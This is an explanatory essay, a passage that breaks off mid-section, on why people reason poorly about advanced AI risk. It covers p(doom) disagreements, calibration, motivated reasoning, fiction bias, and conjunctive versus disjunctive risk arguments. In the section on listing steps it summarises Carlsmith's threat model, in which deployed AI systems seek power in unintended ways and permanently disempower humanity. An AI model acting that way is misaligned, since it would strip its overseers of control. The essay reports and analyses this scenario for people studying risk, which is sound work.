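# Why it is hard to reason carefully about advanced AI and other speculative, high-stakes technologies

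## The question and how it can be tested

People who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that would match or outdo humans at most intellectual work, disagree about how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Some put the chance far below 1% and others above 90%, though many on both sides know the same arguments. According to the essay *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Joe Carlsmith and Nate Soares each published a careful case in 2022, with Carlsmith estimating about 5% and Soares above 90%. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, brought worried experts and sceptical forecasters together to work on their disagreement, the experts put the risk by 2100 at 20% and the forecasters put it at 0.12%.

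Some of the gap arises because people define the outcome differently. People in the field call the figure p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some of them use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Experts also differ in what they have read. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that many had never encountered concepts that safety researchers treat as basic. But these differences explain little of the disagreement between people like Carlsmith and Soares, who both know the subject well. It is natural to suspect that much of the reasoning about advanced AI is bad, and people who suspect this disagree about the cause.

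### Speculative technologies and high stakes

Here, a technology is speculative when nobody has yet observed its decisive effects. Nuclear weapons were speculative until the summer of 1945. Anyone can test the many AI systems that already exist. The speculative part is what a system far more capable than any person would do, and whether people could stop it. Car insurers can use records of millions of accidents to price a policy, but estimates of catastrophe from AI rest on theory, expert judgement and reasoning about scenarios that have never occurred, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes.

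The stakes are high because some of those scenarios involve existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. He argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that, on many theories of value, even a small reduction in this risk has enormous expected value.

When the stakes are high, even a small error in estimating a probability can be serious. In most of life, nobody needs to distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.2% chance. But if the event is the death of everyone alive, the difference is more than eight million lives in expectation. The mathematician Gowers (2026) uses this calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* to explain why small contributions to AI safety might be worth making. Overestimating a risk also does harm.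 In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) complains that talk of AI doom draws attention away from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, which remain threats.

### Three explanations

According to the special-features explanation, somebody who reasons well about bridges or medicines can go badly wrong about AI because features of the subject set off reactions that bridges and medicines do not. Advanced AI is abstract, since the systems in question do not exist and their dangers have no victims to point to. It also resembles fiction. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Shendruk (2026) explained p(doom) by telling her readers to think of Skynet and HAL 9000, the murderous computers of the *Terminator* films and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The subject is becoming political, and Field observes that people in online debates already call one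 another "doomer" and "accelerationist". Its stakes are also so extreme that a person may be unable to think about them steadily.

The general-limits explanation holds that AI is hard to reason about for the same reason as many other complex questions. People reason well when they quickly learn of their mistakes, and poorly on complex questions where they learn of them late or never. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now among the best-known pessimists about AI, took this view in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), which reviewed the ordinary errors that psychologists had found in people guessing about words, dice and floods, and argued that the same errors would affect judgements of global danger. For instance, people judge how common an event is by how easily they can recall examples, and there are no examples of human extinction to recall.

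The amplification explanation combines the two, holding that general weaknesses in human thinking affect every subject and that features of this one make them worse. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* takes roughly this position. It argues that people's bias in favour of their existing beliefs has small effects on easy questions that nobody feels strongly about, and larger effects on complex, emotionally important ones. Its author studied the brain basis of bias before moving to AI safety. A bias that does little harm when someone is choosing a washing machine might do a lot when the same person is judging the future of humanity.

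The best remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the problem is abstractness, better examples should help. If it is politics, keeping party labels out of the discussion should help. If the limits are general, neither will do much, and people would do better to lower their confidence and look for any feedback they can get. None of the explanations settles who is wrong. Fear of sounding like a science-fiction fan could push an estimate down, and a vivid film could push it up.

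### Credence, calibration and two kinds of bias

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. Philosophers usually write it as a number from 0 to 1, with larger numbers for greater confidence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Disagreement*, 2018). Someone who concludes from a weather report that there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain.

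Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days, and it rains on about seventy of them, the forecaster is well calibrated. Calibration is a property of a whole set of judgements, so a single dry day after a 70% forecast does not show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated.

This makes p(doom) hard to test. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who did much to make forecasting measurable, asked forecasters to tie each prediction to an objective measure, set a deadline, and wait. As Harford remarks, waiting is not a satisfactory method when the prediction is the death of all humans. If the prediction comes true, nobody will be left to score it. If it does not, survival may reveal little about whose estimate was better. Someone who said 1% gave survival a probability of 0.99, and someone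 who said 10% gave it 0.90, so survival would favour the 1% estimate by a ratio of only 1.1. Survival would favour the 1% estimate over one of 90% by a ratio of about ten, but that evidence would arrive only after the deadline.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, whatever the reason for doing so. For example, a man who has decided that his new neighbour is inconsiderate remembers the two loud parties and forgets the forty quiet weekends. When the neighbour brings round a misdelivered parcel, he wonders whether the neighbour wants something in return. He does this even though he gains nothing from the belief and might well be happier without it.

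Motivated reasoning is the largely unconscious tendency to reach conclusions that are comfortable or useful to the reasoner. It is one cause of confirmation bias. Others are that a belief fits a person's other beliefs, or that the person distrusts whoever brings the contrary evidence. Gowers gives an example of motivated reasoning from his own life. He had heard that nobody could read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, a philosophical case against the way humans treat animals, without becoming a vegetarian. He never read it and went on eating meat, feeling only slightly uncomfortable. He admits that part of him resisted the arguments about AI for the same reason. If he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he would have to ask himself whether he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk.

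Gowers noticed what he was doing, so his is a mild case. According to *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, people usually turn away from an unwelcome thought before they have consciously faced it. This can favor optimism or pessimism, since some people want to look forward to a bright future and others are attached to seeing themselves as someone who dares to face doom.

Motivated reasoning is easy to confuse with lying and with ignorance. A liar doesn't believe what he says, but a motivated reasoner does. An ignorant person lacks the relevant facts and may well change his mind when he gets them, whereas Gowers had the arguments within reach and didn't engage with them. All three can look alike from outside. An engineer at an AI company who calls the risk negligible may be lying to protect her employer, may never have come across the case for worry, or may have come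 across it and shied away from thinking about it. Changing the circumstances should help tell these apart. People should lie less when they can answer in private and have nothing to lose by being honest. Ignorance should shrink when somebody supplies the facts. Motivated reasoning should weaken when the conclusion stops mattering to the reasoner, even if the facts stay the same.

People's conclusions alone are not enough to establish a motive. The same essay cites a formal proof by Little (2025) that when researchers know a person's loyalties but not his earlier beliefs, they can always explain his conclusions equally well by assuming that he has no motive and started from different beliefs.

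### What each explanation predicts

If a special feature of AI as a subject causes people's errors about it, removing that feature should reduce the errors, and errors should be rare on subjects that never had it. If the errors come from general limits on reasoning, people should make equally large errors on dull, concrete, unpolitical questions where feedback is equally poor. If special features amplify general weaknesses, errors should occur on all subjects and increase as the features become stronger.

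An imaginary test makes the contrast clearer. A researcher has two lists of equally complex questions, on subjects where people get equally little feedback. One list is dull, with questions such as what various towns spent on maintaining their sewers between 1900 and 1980. The other list has the suspected feature, so if that feature is politics, every question on it divides the parties. The researcher knows the true answers from archives. She asks people to give only answers they are 90% sure of, then counts how many are right. The figures in the table are invented.

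| Explanation | Right on the dull list | Right on the charged list |
|---|---|---|
| Special features | 90% | 60% |
| General limits | 60% | 60% |
| Amplification | 75% | 60% |

The result for the charged list is the same in every row, so studying that list alone would show that people are overconfident about charged questions, but not why. Telling the explanations apart requires the dull list. A record of bad reasoning about AI therefore cannot by itself show which explanation is correct.

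The table also shows that amplification is harder to refute than the other two explanations. The special-features explanation requires nearly perfect performance on the dull list, and the general-limits explanation requires equal scores, but any result in between fits amplification. It should therefore have to make a more specific prediction. If features amplify existing weaknesses, they should do little harm where evidence is plentiful and feedback is quick, because general weaknesses do little damage there. Political heat, for example, should do most of its harm on questions where the evidence is thin. If it does just as much harm on questions that anyone could check in a minute, it is probably a separate source of error.

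A simple comparison between advanced AI and an ordinary subject changes many features at once. AI is abstract, reminiscent of films, increasingly political and extreme in its stakes, and it offers almost no feedback on the questions that matter most. Experimenters can do better by varying one feature and holding the rest constant, for instance by describing the same hazard as near or far away. Even then, the change may introduce other differences. A concrete description of a disaster usually contains more information than an abstract one, and a reader who responds to the added information has not made a mistake.

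### Disagreement and error

All three explanations try to account for errors, but disagreement alone does not show that anyone has made one. *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* (Walker 2022) quotes the philosopher Gideon Rosen, who thought it obvious that reasonable people can disagree about the same body of evidence. Juries split in hard cases, for example, and palaeontologists argue about what killed the dinosaurs. Philosophers call this view permissiveness. The rival view, uniqueness, is that a given body of evidence supports at most one rational response.

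Walker sets out an argument for permissiveness that suits AI. In the example, two people use different but highly reliable methods of judgement, which agree 98% of the time. In the other 2% they conflict, and each is right in half of those conflicts. Both people seem reasonable to trust their own method, even though they know that they will sometimes disagree and that one of them will then be wrong. When evidence is thin, judgements depend more on the method, so we would expect such conflicts to be more common.

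Walker himself doubts that permissiveness can account for disputes with many rival positions, or for disputes over which view is actually true, and estimates of AI risk take many different values. Permissiveness also has an arithmetic limit. If two people answer the same hundred questions, and one says 1% every time while the other says 90%, at most one of them can be well calibrated, because the events happen at a single rate. But nobody has a hundred separate AI transitions to score, and this limit can't be applied to a single event.

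If Uniqueness is true, a disagreement shows that someone has made a mistake only when the parties have the same evidence, and they seldom share all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the main factors that determine how well placed a person is to answer a question, including evidence, background knowledge, time, distraction, attention and bias. Of these, only bias is plainly a fault of reasoning. A machine-learning engineer and a moral philosopher who reach different credences about AI may have spent twenty years reading different things.

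A fair test therefore has to detect errors without relying on disagreement or waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. One sign of error is poor calibration on related questions that do get answered, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year. Another is incoherence. People who give a higher probability to an AI-designed pandemic than to a pandemic of any origin are mistaken whatever happens, because every AI-designed pandemic is a pandemic. The third is sensitivity to irrelevant information, as when a person finds an argument weaker after learning which political party likes it. Researchers can look for all three signs both in reasoning about AI and in reasoning about more familiar subjects, such as sewers.

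## Arguments that advanced AI is unusually hard to think about

Critics have proposed that abstractness, fiction, politics, extreme stakes and the speculative nature of the whole subject might mislead a careful person about AI. Polls can test the role of politics better than argument can. Much of the evidence for the other features is introspective, from people who noticed something odd in their own thinking and wrote it down. Such reports are decent evidence that the oddity exists but poor evidence of how common it is.

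### Abstractness

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) describes how Carlsmith came to take AI risk seriously but felt almost nothing about it. He first heard about it in 2013, from someone who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. Later he read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, decided that the argument was strong enough to take seriously, and went to work on the subject himself. He pictured charred cities when he thought about nuclear war and body bags when he thought about engineered diseases, but he had no picture for AI. He once asked someone at the institute how he should imagine AI killing them, and the person answered "whirling knives".

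At the time, he treated this lack of feeling as a reason for doubt. If he believed that AI might kill everyone, yet still expected life to go on as normal, perhaps part of him had noticed a flaw in the argument. He now gives this lack of feeling less weight. To help explain why, he quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who says that abstraction "is a thing about your mind, and not the world". Calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935 because it hadn't happened yet.

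Grace's remark shows that a danger can feel unreal without being unlikely, but it isn't evidence that the danger is likely. Some disasters that people in 1935 imagined just as dimly never came. Many expected bombers to drop poison gas on London, for example, and none did. The comparison with 1935 also makes AI look less unusual than it is. Most adults then remembered the First World War and knew roughly what another one would involve, whereas nobody has lived through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can.

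Carlsmith's second example is death. Everyone accepts that they will die, but many people only feel it when a doctor shows them the scans, and their earlier calm was not evidence that they wouldn't die. This example weakens the claim that AI is special, because feeling lags behind belief even though death is neither speculative nor technological and the evidence for it could hardly be better. If abstractness matters for AI, it probably matters by making a common weakness worse, which is the amplification explanation.

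### How much more worried a coherent person can expect to become

If feelings lag behind beliefs, they should intensify suddenly when AI becomes concrete. Carlsmith saw this happen around the release of GPT-4 in 2023, when people tried the new model, found it impressive and became much more worried. This was reasonable for anyone who had not expected such a model so soon, but he caught himself reacting to things he had expected. That spring, researchers put 25 artificial agents into a simulated town, where the agents held a Valentine's Day party. When he opened the paper, he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself, even though a year earlier he would have said that somebody would very probably build such a simulation.

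A rule of probability explains what is wrong with this. A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she expects to hold later, with each one weighted by how likely she thinks it is. If that average were higher than her credence today, she would already have a reason to be more confident. The rule limits how much her credence can be expected to grow. Write p for today's credence, Q for the later one, and E[Q] for the weighted average of its possible values. Then, for any number k above 1:

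p = E[Q] ≥ kp × Pr(Q ≥ kp), because Q is never negative and is at least kp whenever that event occurs.

Dividing both sides by kp gives Pr(Q ≥ kp) ≤ 1/k.

So she should think her credence is at most 50% likely to double and at most 10% likely to grow tenfold. The same limit applies to the chance that her credence will ever get that high. This follows if we take "later" to mean the first day on which her credence reaches kp, or the last day of her life if it never does.

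The limit is most restrictive for people with very low estimates. Carlsmith uses the example of the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate should think there is at most a one in 50,000 chance that it will ever rise to 1%. If she also thinks that a startlingly capable AI system will probably appear within a few years, and suspects that seeing it would raise her estimate to 1%, her opinions contradict each other. Extreme pessimists face the same limit. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%, because that would multiply her estimated chance of survival by a hundred. Thorstad himself can avoid this problem because, according to Carlsmith, he doubts that estimating AI risk makes methodological sense at all, and the limit doesn't apply to someone who declines to give a number.

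The contradiction could cost money. Imagine a woman who thinks that if the next model turns out to be frighteningly capable, the risk of catastrophe will be 20%. She agrees that in that case she will sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her, so the deal looks like a profit of $10. The model arrives, she is shaken, and her credence goes to 50%. The ticket is now worth $50 to her and she has to hand it over for $30. (Nobody could collect on this particular bet, but the inconsistency is the same.)

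A coherent person can sometimes predict the direction in which she will change her mind, though people sometimes conclude that she never can. Grace suggested an example that shows this. A passenger in a boat drifting down a river is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. She knows that if there isn't, she will pass a sign saying so after one mile. If there is a waterfall, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill her.

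Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to AGI by some date and a 10% chance to catastrophe if it comes, with no risk if it doesn't. Her credence in catastrophe today is 0.8 × 10% = 8%. If she learns that AGI is coming, which she thinks is 80% likely, her credence will rise to 10%, and if she learns that it isn't, her credence will fall to zero. The probability-weighted average is still 8%, so she is coherent even though she is 80% sure that she will become more worried about a catastrophe she thinks will probably never happen.

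The limit still applies to her. A rise from 8% to 10% is a factor of 1.25, and 1/1.25 is 80%, so the probability in the example is the highest the rule allows. The rule allows at most a 16% probability of a rise to 50%. If the approach of AGI alone took her to 50%, she would have to explain what she had learned beyond the fact that it was approaching. The example also assumes that she can't tell a big waterfall from a small one until she is close. If early AI systems give clues about whether people can control later ones, somebody who thinks the risk is small should expect most of those clues to be reassuring.

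Carlsmith applied this rule to his own estimates. He had estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then, which implies a risk of about 8% if such systems arrive. But he expected to feel much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when facing machines that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. The rule did not require this, since he could also have resolved the mismatch between his estimate and his expected fear by deciding that the fear would be excessive.

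Carlsmith is also careful not to push the mathematics too far. A friend pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato may say one in 10^50 and, a moment later, one in 10^40. Her credence has risen ten-billionfold without any astonishing evidence, because neither number meant much. The rule describes a reasoner who has already worked out everything her opinions imply, but real people change their minds partly by thinking. Carlsmith adds that someone who finds her old estimate was too low should say so and change it, even if that makes her look inconsistent. This makes the rule hard to use against anyone else. Polls can show whether the AI incidents of 2026 changed people's minds, but usually not what those people had expected to think.

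### Whether to trust the feeling

The rule assumes that a person trusts her later judgement. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that once she is on board she will think a crash far more likely, but she would be foolish to raise her estimate now. Carlsmith concedes that fear of AI might be like this. He trusts his later self anyway because it will have seen a lot more, though he calls this a judgement call. He also thinks that if he meets AGI and finds it less frightening than he expected, that should count as evidence too.

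People are often right to resist a clever argument for a bizarre conclusion even when they can't find the mistake, because such arguments usually contain one. Carlsmith accepts that feelings can be smarter than explicit reasoning, and warns that people who tell others to ignore their gut are sometimes trying to get past a useful defence. How reliable a gut feeling is depends on the experience behind it. A mechanic who dislikes the sound of an engine has heard thousands of engines, but nobody has lived through the arrival of AGI, so a feeling that everything will carry on as normal mostly reflects the fact that it always has. That is some evidence, but a person can include it in her explicit estimate like any other evidence.

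Overriding the feeling can also be harmful. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a response to Carlsmith's essay, describes how its author came to feel what he already believed about AI, at about the same time as he came to feel that he would one day die. He became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work, put off his exams and thought less clearly. He also examined his beliefs about AI more closely, and thinks his opinions on AI safety improved somewhat, but not enough to be worth it. He adds that his case may not generalise, since he had a history of obsessive rumination and other troubles at the time. Carlsmith replied that how to live with such feelings is a separate question from whether they track the truth. The two questions overlap in this case, because the author says he lost some of his ability to reason well.

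### Resemblance to fiction

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" objects to people citing *The Matrix* or the *Terminator* films in discussions of AI as though they were historical cases. When a historian cites a past war, the war happened, and whatever caused it may still be at work. A screenwriter invented the war with the machines because the story needed a villain and heroes with a fighting chance, so the film isn't evidence of what AI would do. Adding "of course, it's only a film" doesn't fully fix the problem, because people still start from the film's version of the future and adjust from there.

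Bostrom described a related error, good-story bias, in 2002. If people get their sense of what is realistic from films and novels, they will overestimate how likely futures that make good stories are and underestimate how likely dull ones are. Hardly any films show humanity suddenly dying out with no warning, struggle or successor, because that would make a bad film, but this doesn't affect how likely such an extinction is.

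For AI, this kind of bias should lead people to expect hateful robots and open war, and to overlook a gradual loss of control to systems that aren't hostile. It won't necessarily make them overestimate the total risk, because humans win in most films about such wars. Yudkowsky lists films in which the world gets saved as one possible reason people do so little about existential risks. The bias can also misdirect people who take a danger seriously. He cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the United States was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorism while cutting money for emergency services that could have responded to any disaster.

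People also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a claim because it appears in a film. Yudkowsky imagines a novel about an asteroid that destroys civilisation. A critic might be right to call the book apocalyptic and naive, but finding out how often asteroids hit the Earth requires studying astronomy and the historical record. Carlsmith's laugh in 2013 was a small case of this mistake, and he later noticed a stranger one. He had assumed that the real future could not look like science fiction, so he missed the fairly easy prediction that people would one day just talk to an intelligent computer, even though he had used Siri.

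Advanced AI can be hard to picture even though films have made images of it familiar, because those images may be of the wrong thing. A person who has the Terminator in mind may find it no easier to imagine a company that gradually hands its decisions to software it doesn't understand. In principle, she can correct for the film's influence by asking what she would think if it had never been made. Experiments are needed to test whether people can actually do this and how much stories change their estimates.

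### Extreme stakes

Yudkowsky ends his 2008 review of ordinary biases with a problem he thinks is peculiar to existential risk. People discuss the 1918 influenza, which killed between 25 and 50 million people, and the Second World War, which killed about 60 million, as terrible events. But when the subject is 500 million deaths, or everyone's, he finds that they seem to enter a "separate magisterium", a domain with its own rules. He writes that people who would never hurt a child remark that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive, and people who would be horrified by a proposal to destroy Paris talk calmly about human extinction. They also stop asking for expertise, and treat a happy or an unhappy ending as a matter of taste in stories.

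Yudkowsky argues that people respond to descriptions of events more than to the events. They associate the phrase "end of the world" with myths, prophecies and films, so they treat extinction as a separate magisterium, a subject with its own standards. This differs from scope insensitivity, in which concern grows too slowly as the numbers rise, so that a billion deaths feel only slightly worse than a hundred million. A separate magisterium would make extinction feel less bad than a smaller disaster, or would make people careless about evidence that they would check in any other context. If Yudkowsky is right, people's responses should change abruptly once the number of deaths includes everybody, whereas scope insensitivity alone would make concern level off as the number grew.

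Yudkowsky calls this an anecdotal observation and says no experiments on the psychology of existential risk existed when he wrote. The behaviour he describes also has other possible explanations. Surgeons and actuaries talk calmly about death, and the calm helps them do their jobs. Someone who says humanity deserves to die out may be showing off or may hold a bleak moral view, and neither is a mistake about probability. Evidence that people drop their usual standards of proof would support his claim much better, and this is the part that outsiders could check.

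He also makes a more modest claim, that high stakes don't make people reason better. Experimenters have often found that paying people to avoid a bias doesn't remove it, because they were already trying and didn't know how to do better. He suspects that telling them the survival of humanity was at stake could even make them reason worse, by making them hurry to settle on an answer. If high stakes merely fail to help, that fits the general-limits explanation, whereas the special-features explanation requires them to do harm.

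### From "if" to "then"

The arguments so far identify things that could make a person's credence too high or too low. Critics of speculation often conflate this question of truth with a question of priorities, which is whether people should spend time on such scenarios at all.

*If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes a pattern in how ethicists discussed nanotechnology and proposals to enhance human beings. A sentence begins with a technology that might be possible and ends with a consequence that demands attention now, dropping the "if" along the way. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening of the conditional". He does not dispute that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would face the question of whether withholding the cure amounted to murder. But some people turn this into the charge that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder.

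The mistake is to leave out a multiplication. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving this century, and catastrophe a 10% chance if it does. Her credence in catastrophe is 0.5%. If she forgets the "if" and talks about a 10% risk, she exaggerates it twentyfold. For someone who gives AGI an 80% chance, the same slip turns 8% into 10%, which hardly matters. So how much foreshortening harms the debate about AI depends on how likely AGI is, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about how serious Nordmann's criticism is.

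Nordmann objected to foreshortening, which means treating a merely possible future as if it were likely. One of his examples was a passage in which Bostrom said that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, and that it is therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann read this as an inference from "we can't be sure it's impossible" to "it's as likely as not", and compared it to the creationist demand that biologists prove their theory beyond doubt. That seems unfair, because the passage asks people only to consider a possibility. His contrast with global warming was more convincing. In that case, the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. In 2007 he could fairly say that nobody had shown that such a trend was real for AI. Since then AI has improved enormously,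 and people who expect AGI now point to measured trends. Nordmann distrusted extrapolation too, but extrapolating a trend is not foreshortening if the forecaster says how likely the trend is to continue.

His argument about priorities is that ethical concern is scarce, and that devoting it to incredible futures leaves less for technologies that already exist. Another philosopher replied in the same journal a year later that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without moral guidance just when they were choosing what to develop. On this view, ethicists should work on whatever matters most, and an unlikely outcome can matter a great deal if it is bad enough. This answers the argument about priorities but not the one about truth, since a person can prepare for an unlikely disaster and still be wrong about how unlikely it is. Grunwald takes a position between the two, accepting speculation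 about future technologies if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. He would class it as exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics.

The same dispute has since arisen over AGI. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems. It does not cite Nordmann, but its first complaint resembles his. It objects that people start by assuming AGI may come, then treat its arrival as given, and then let that constrain every other policy choice. It adds a point he did not stress, that whether AGI arrives is partly up to people. Voters and governments have some say over AI, unlike a passenger on Grace's river, who has none over the waterfall, so a forecaster who treats AGI as inevitable may have left their decisions out of the calculation.

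Their second complaint is about false precision. Putting experts' opinions about AGI into the same formulas as observed frequencies hides the difference between the two. This becomes serious when someone multiplies a guess of 1% by an almost unlimited number of future people, because the product then outweighs any harm to people alive today. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who apply Nordmann's idea of foreshortening directly to AI, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that calculations of probabilities and dates were very common. They argue that the numbers make guesswork look objective. That is a fair warning, but a guess in words has the same weakness and is harder to check. Nobody could have shown that Carlsmith's opinions were inconsistent if he had said only that the risk was "worth taking seriously".

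The rest of the AlgorithmWatch paper is mainly about priorities. Müller and Spielkamp say that they take long-term risks seriously, but object that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from discrimination, privately held power and the rights of people living now. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed this "distraction argument" from the popular press and looked for evidence for its steps. They found no evidence, for example, that talk of existential risk had caused the boom in AI investment, and thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT had caused both. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so he is not neutral in this dispute. But even if the distraction argument is right about priorities, it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

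## Arguments that the limits are those of all careful thought

People also do badly at picking shares and predicting wars, though neither subject is abstract or new. The arguments that these limits apply to all careful thought are mostly about what happens to judgement when people can't check it.

### Judgement without feedback

Experts often sense the right answer before they can explain it. A fire commander may feel that a floor is about to give way and order everyone out without knowing what tipped him off. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published a joint paper on when to trust such feelings. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. According to *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, they agreed that good intuition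 requires an environment with stable regularities, enough practice at recognising them, and quick, clear feedback.

Firefighting and chess meet these conditions, but long-range political forecasting does not. Burning buildings all obey the same physics, and a fire commander sees many of them and learns within minutes whether he judged each one correctly. An analyst who predicts that a government will fall within twenty years may have retired before anyone knows whether she was right. By then, so much else will have changed that she can't easily tell which part of her reasoning failed. She may still feel as sure of her hunches as the commander is of his. Kahneman and Klein had the same doubts about clinical psychologists and stock-pickers.

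In many fields with poor feedback, experts predict less accurately than very simple formulas, partly because experts are inconsistent. A judge guessing whether a prisoner will reoffend might be swayed by the man's manner or a detail of his story, when his past behaviour would have been a better guide. A formula that only counts previous convictions at least gives the same answer for the same record every time.

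In the essay, Seth Herd adds broad questions about AI to the list of subjects where intuition won't work well. Intuition can work better on narrow questions. An engineer who finds out by evening whether her change to a training run helped may develop excellent intuitions about training runs. But those intuitions won't help her much in judging whether people could control a system much smarter than themselves, and Herd thinks justified confidence on narrow questions tends to carry over to broad ones. He has a similar doubt about superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term predictions, because they practised on questions that were soon answered.

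People can still gain knowledge when feedback is poor. Astronomers can predict an eclipse that none of them will live to see, because they have tested the same theory on many earlier eclipses. So explicit reasoning can succeed where people lack the experience to form reliable intuitions, if it uses a theory that has been tested elsewhere. Nobody has a theory like that for AGI. People build their own models instead, and their conclusions can depend heavily on which model they choose.

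### Listing what must go wrong or what must go right

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reached his estimate of about 5% by dividing the path to catastrophe into six steps, all by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outdo the best humans at tasks such as science or persuasion.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
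3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith gave the first three steps 65%, 80% and 40%, which multiply to about 21%. His overall estimate was about 5%, so the other three together come to roughly 25%.

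This argument is conjunctive, meaning that disaster requires every step to hold, whereas Nate Soares's argument is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures is enough for disaster. In Herd's summary, Soares thinks that if people develop AGI soon, things will go well only if three conditions hold: the world is in a state where somebody could use AI to make things good, researchers have solved the technical problem of getting AI to do what good people want, and the organisation that builds it works well enough to use it that way. Soares thinks each condition is unlikely to hold, so he puts the chance of disaster above 90%.

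An estimate of risk can depend heavily on whether someone lists the steps to disaster or the conditions for safety. Suppose a woman reads a list of six steps to disaster and gives each a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. This puts the chance of disaster at 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. The next day she reads a list of three conditions for safety and gives each a 40% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that all three hold is 0.4³, or 6.4%, which puts the chance of disaster at 94%. She gave the bad outcome a 60% chance for every item on both lists, but if the lists are about the same disaster, her two estimates contradict each other.

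A family waiting for a new kitchen can also make either outcome seem unlikely, depending on how they think about it. If they imagine the supplier sending the wrong cupboards, the replacements taking six weeks and the fitter being away in December, a delay seems unlikely. If they list everything that has to go right, including the plumber, the electrician, the tiles, the cupboards and the inspector, finishing by Christmas seems unlikely.

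In both cases, the mistake lies in the probabilities given to the premises, not in multiplying them. Carlsmith warns that people may fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true. Someone who had watched AI systems seize enough power to do a trillion dollars of damage would know more about how well people were coping, and might find the next step far more likely than it looks today. People are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the result. If the woman had merged her six steps into three and still given each 60%, she would have got 22%. Carlsmith treats his own figure as a lower bound because AI could cause this kind of catastrophe without every step happening.

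To counter these problems, he restated his argument with fewer premises, and also in positive terms, as the probability that people will be fine. He points out that short arguments can mislead too, because one innocent-looking premise can hide several events that all have to happen.

Soares's list has this weakness in reverse, as he accepts. A society competent enough to solve one of his problems is more likely to solve the others, so the probability of survival is higher than the product of the separate probabilities. He remains pessimistic because he thinks people handle most things badly, and he gives the American government's response to COVID-19 as an example. He says his case would fail if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. Humanity's competence is therefore a crux for him, a question whose answer would change his mind about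 the larger one. Arguing about that would probably be more useful for him and Carlsmith than comparing their overall probabilities.

Nobody has measured how much such framings sway experts. Herd looked for experiments and found none close enough to use. He reports that he can, with effort, make both frameworks agree with his own estimate, but that simply accepting either would have moved him much closer to its author's conclusion. People's conclusions could also influence which framing they choose, since a person who already expects disaster will find it natural to ask what would have to go right.

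### Choosing what to compare AI with

Someone who distrusts long chains of premises can ask instead how often similar things have happened before, but she then has to choose which past cases to count, called the reference class. An insurer pricing a policy for a sixty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons would get very different answers depending on whether it counted him among smokers or among runners. The insurer can settle the matter by looking up what happened to other runners who smoked, but someone reasoning about AGI has no earlier AGIs to look up.

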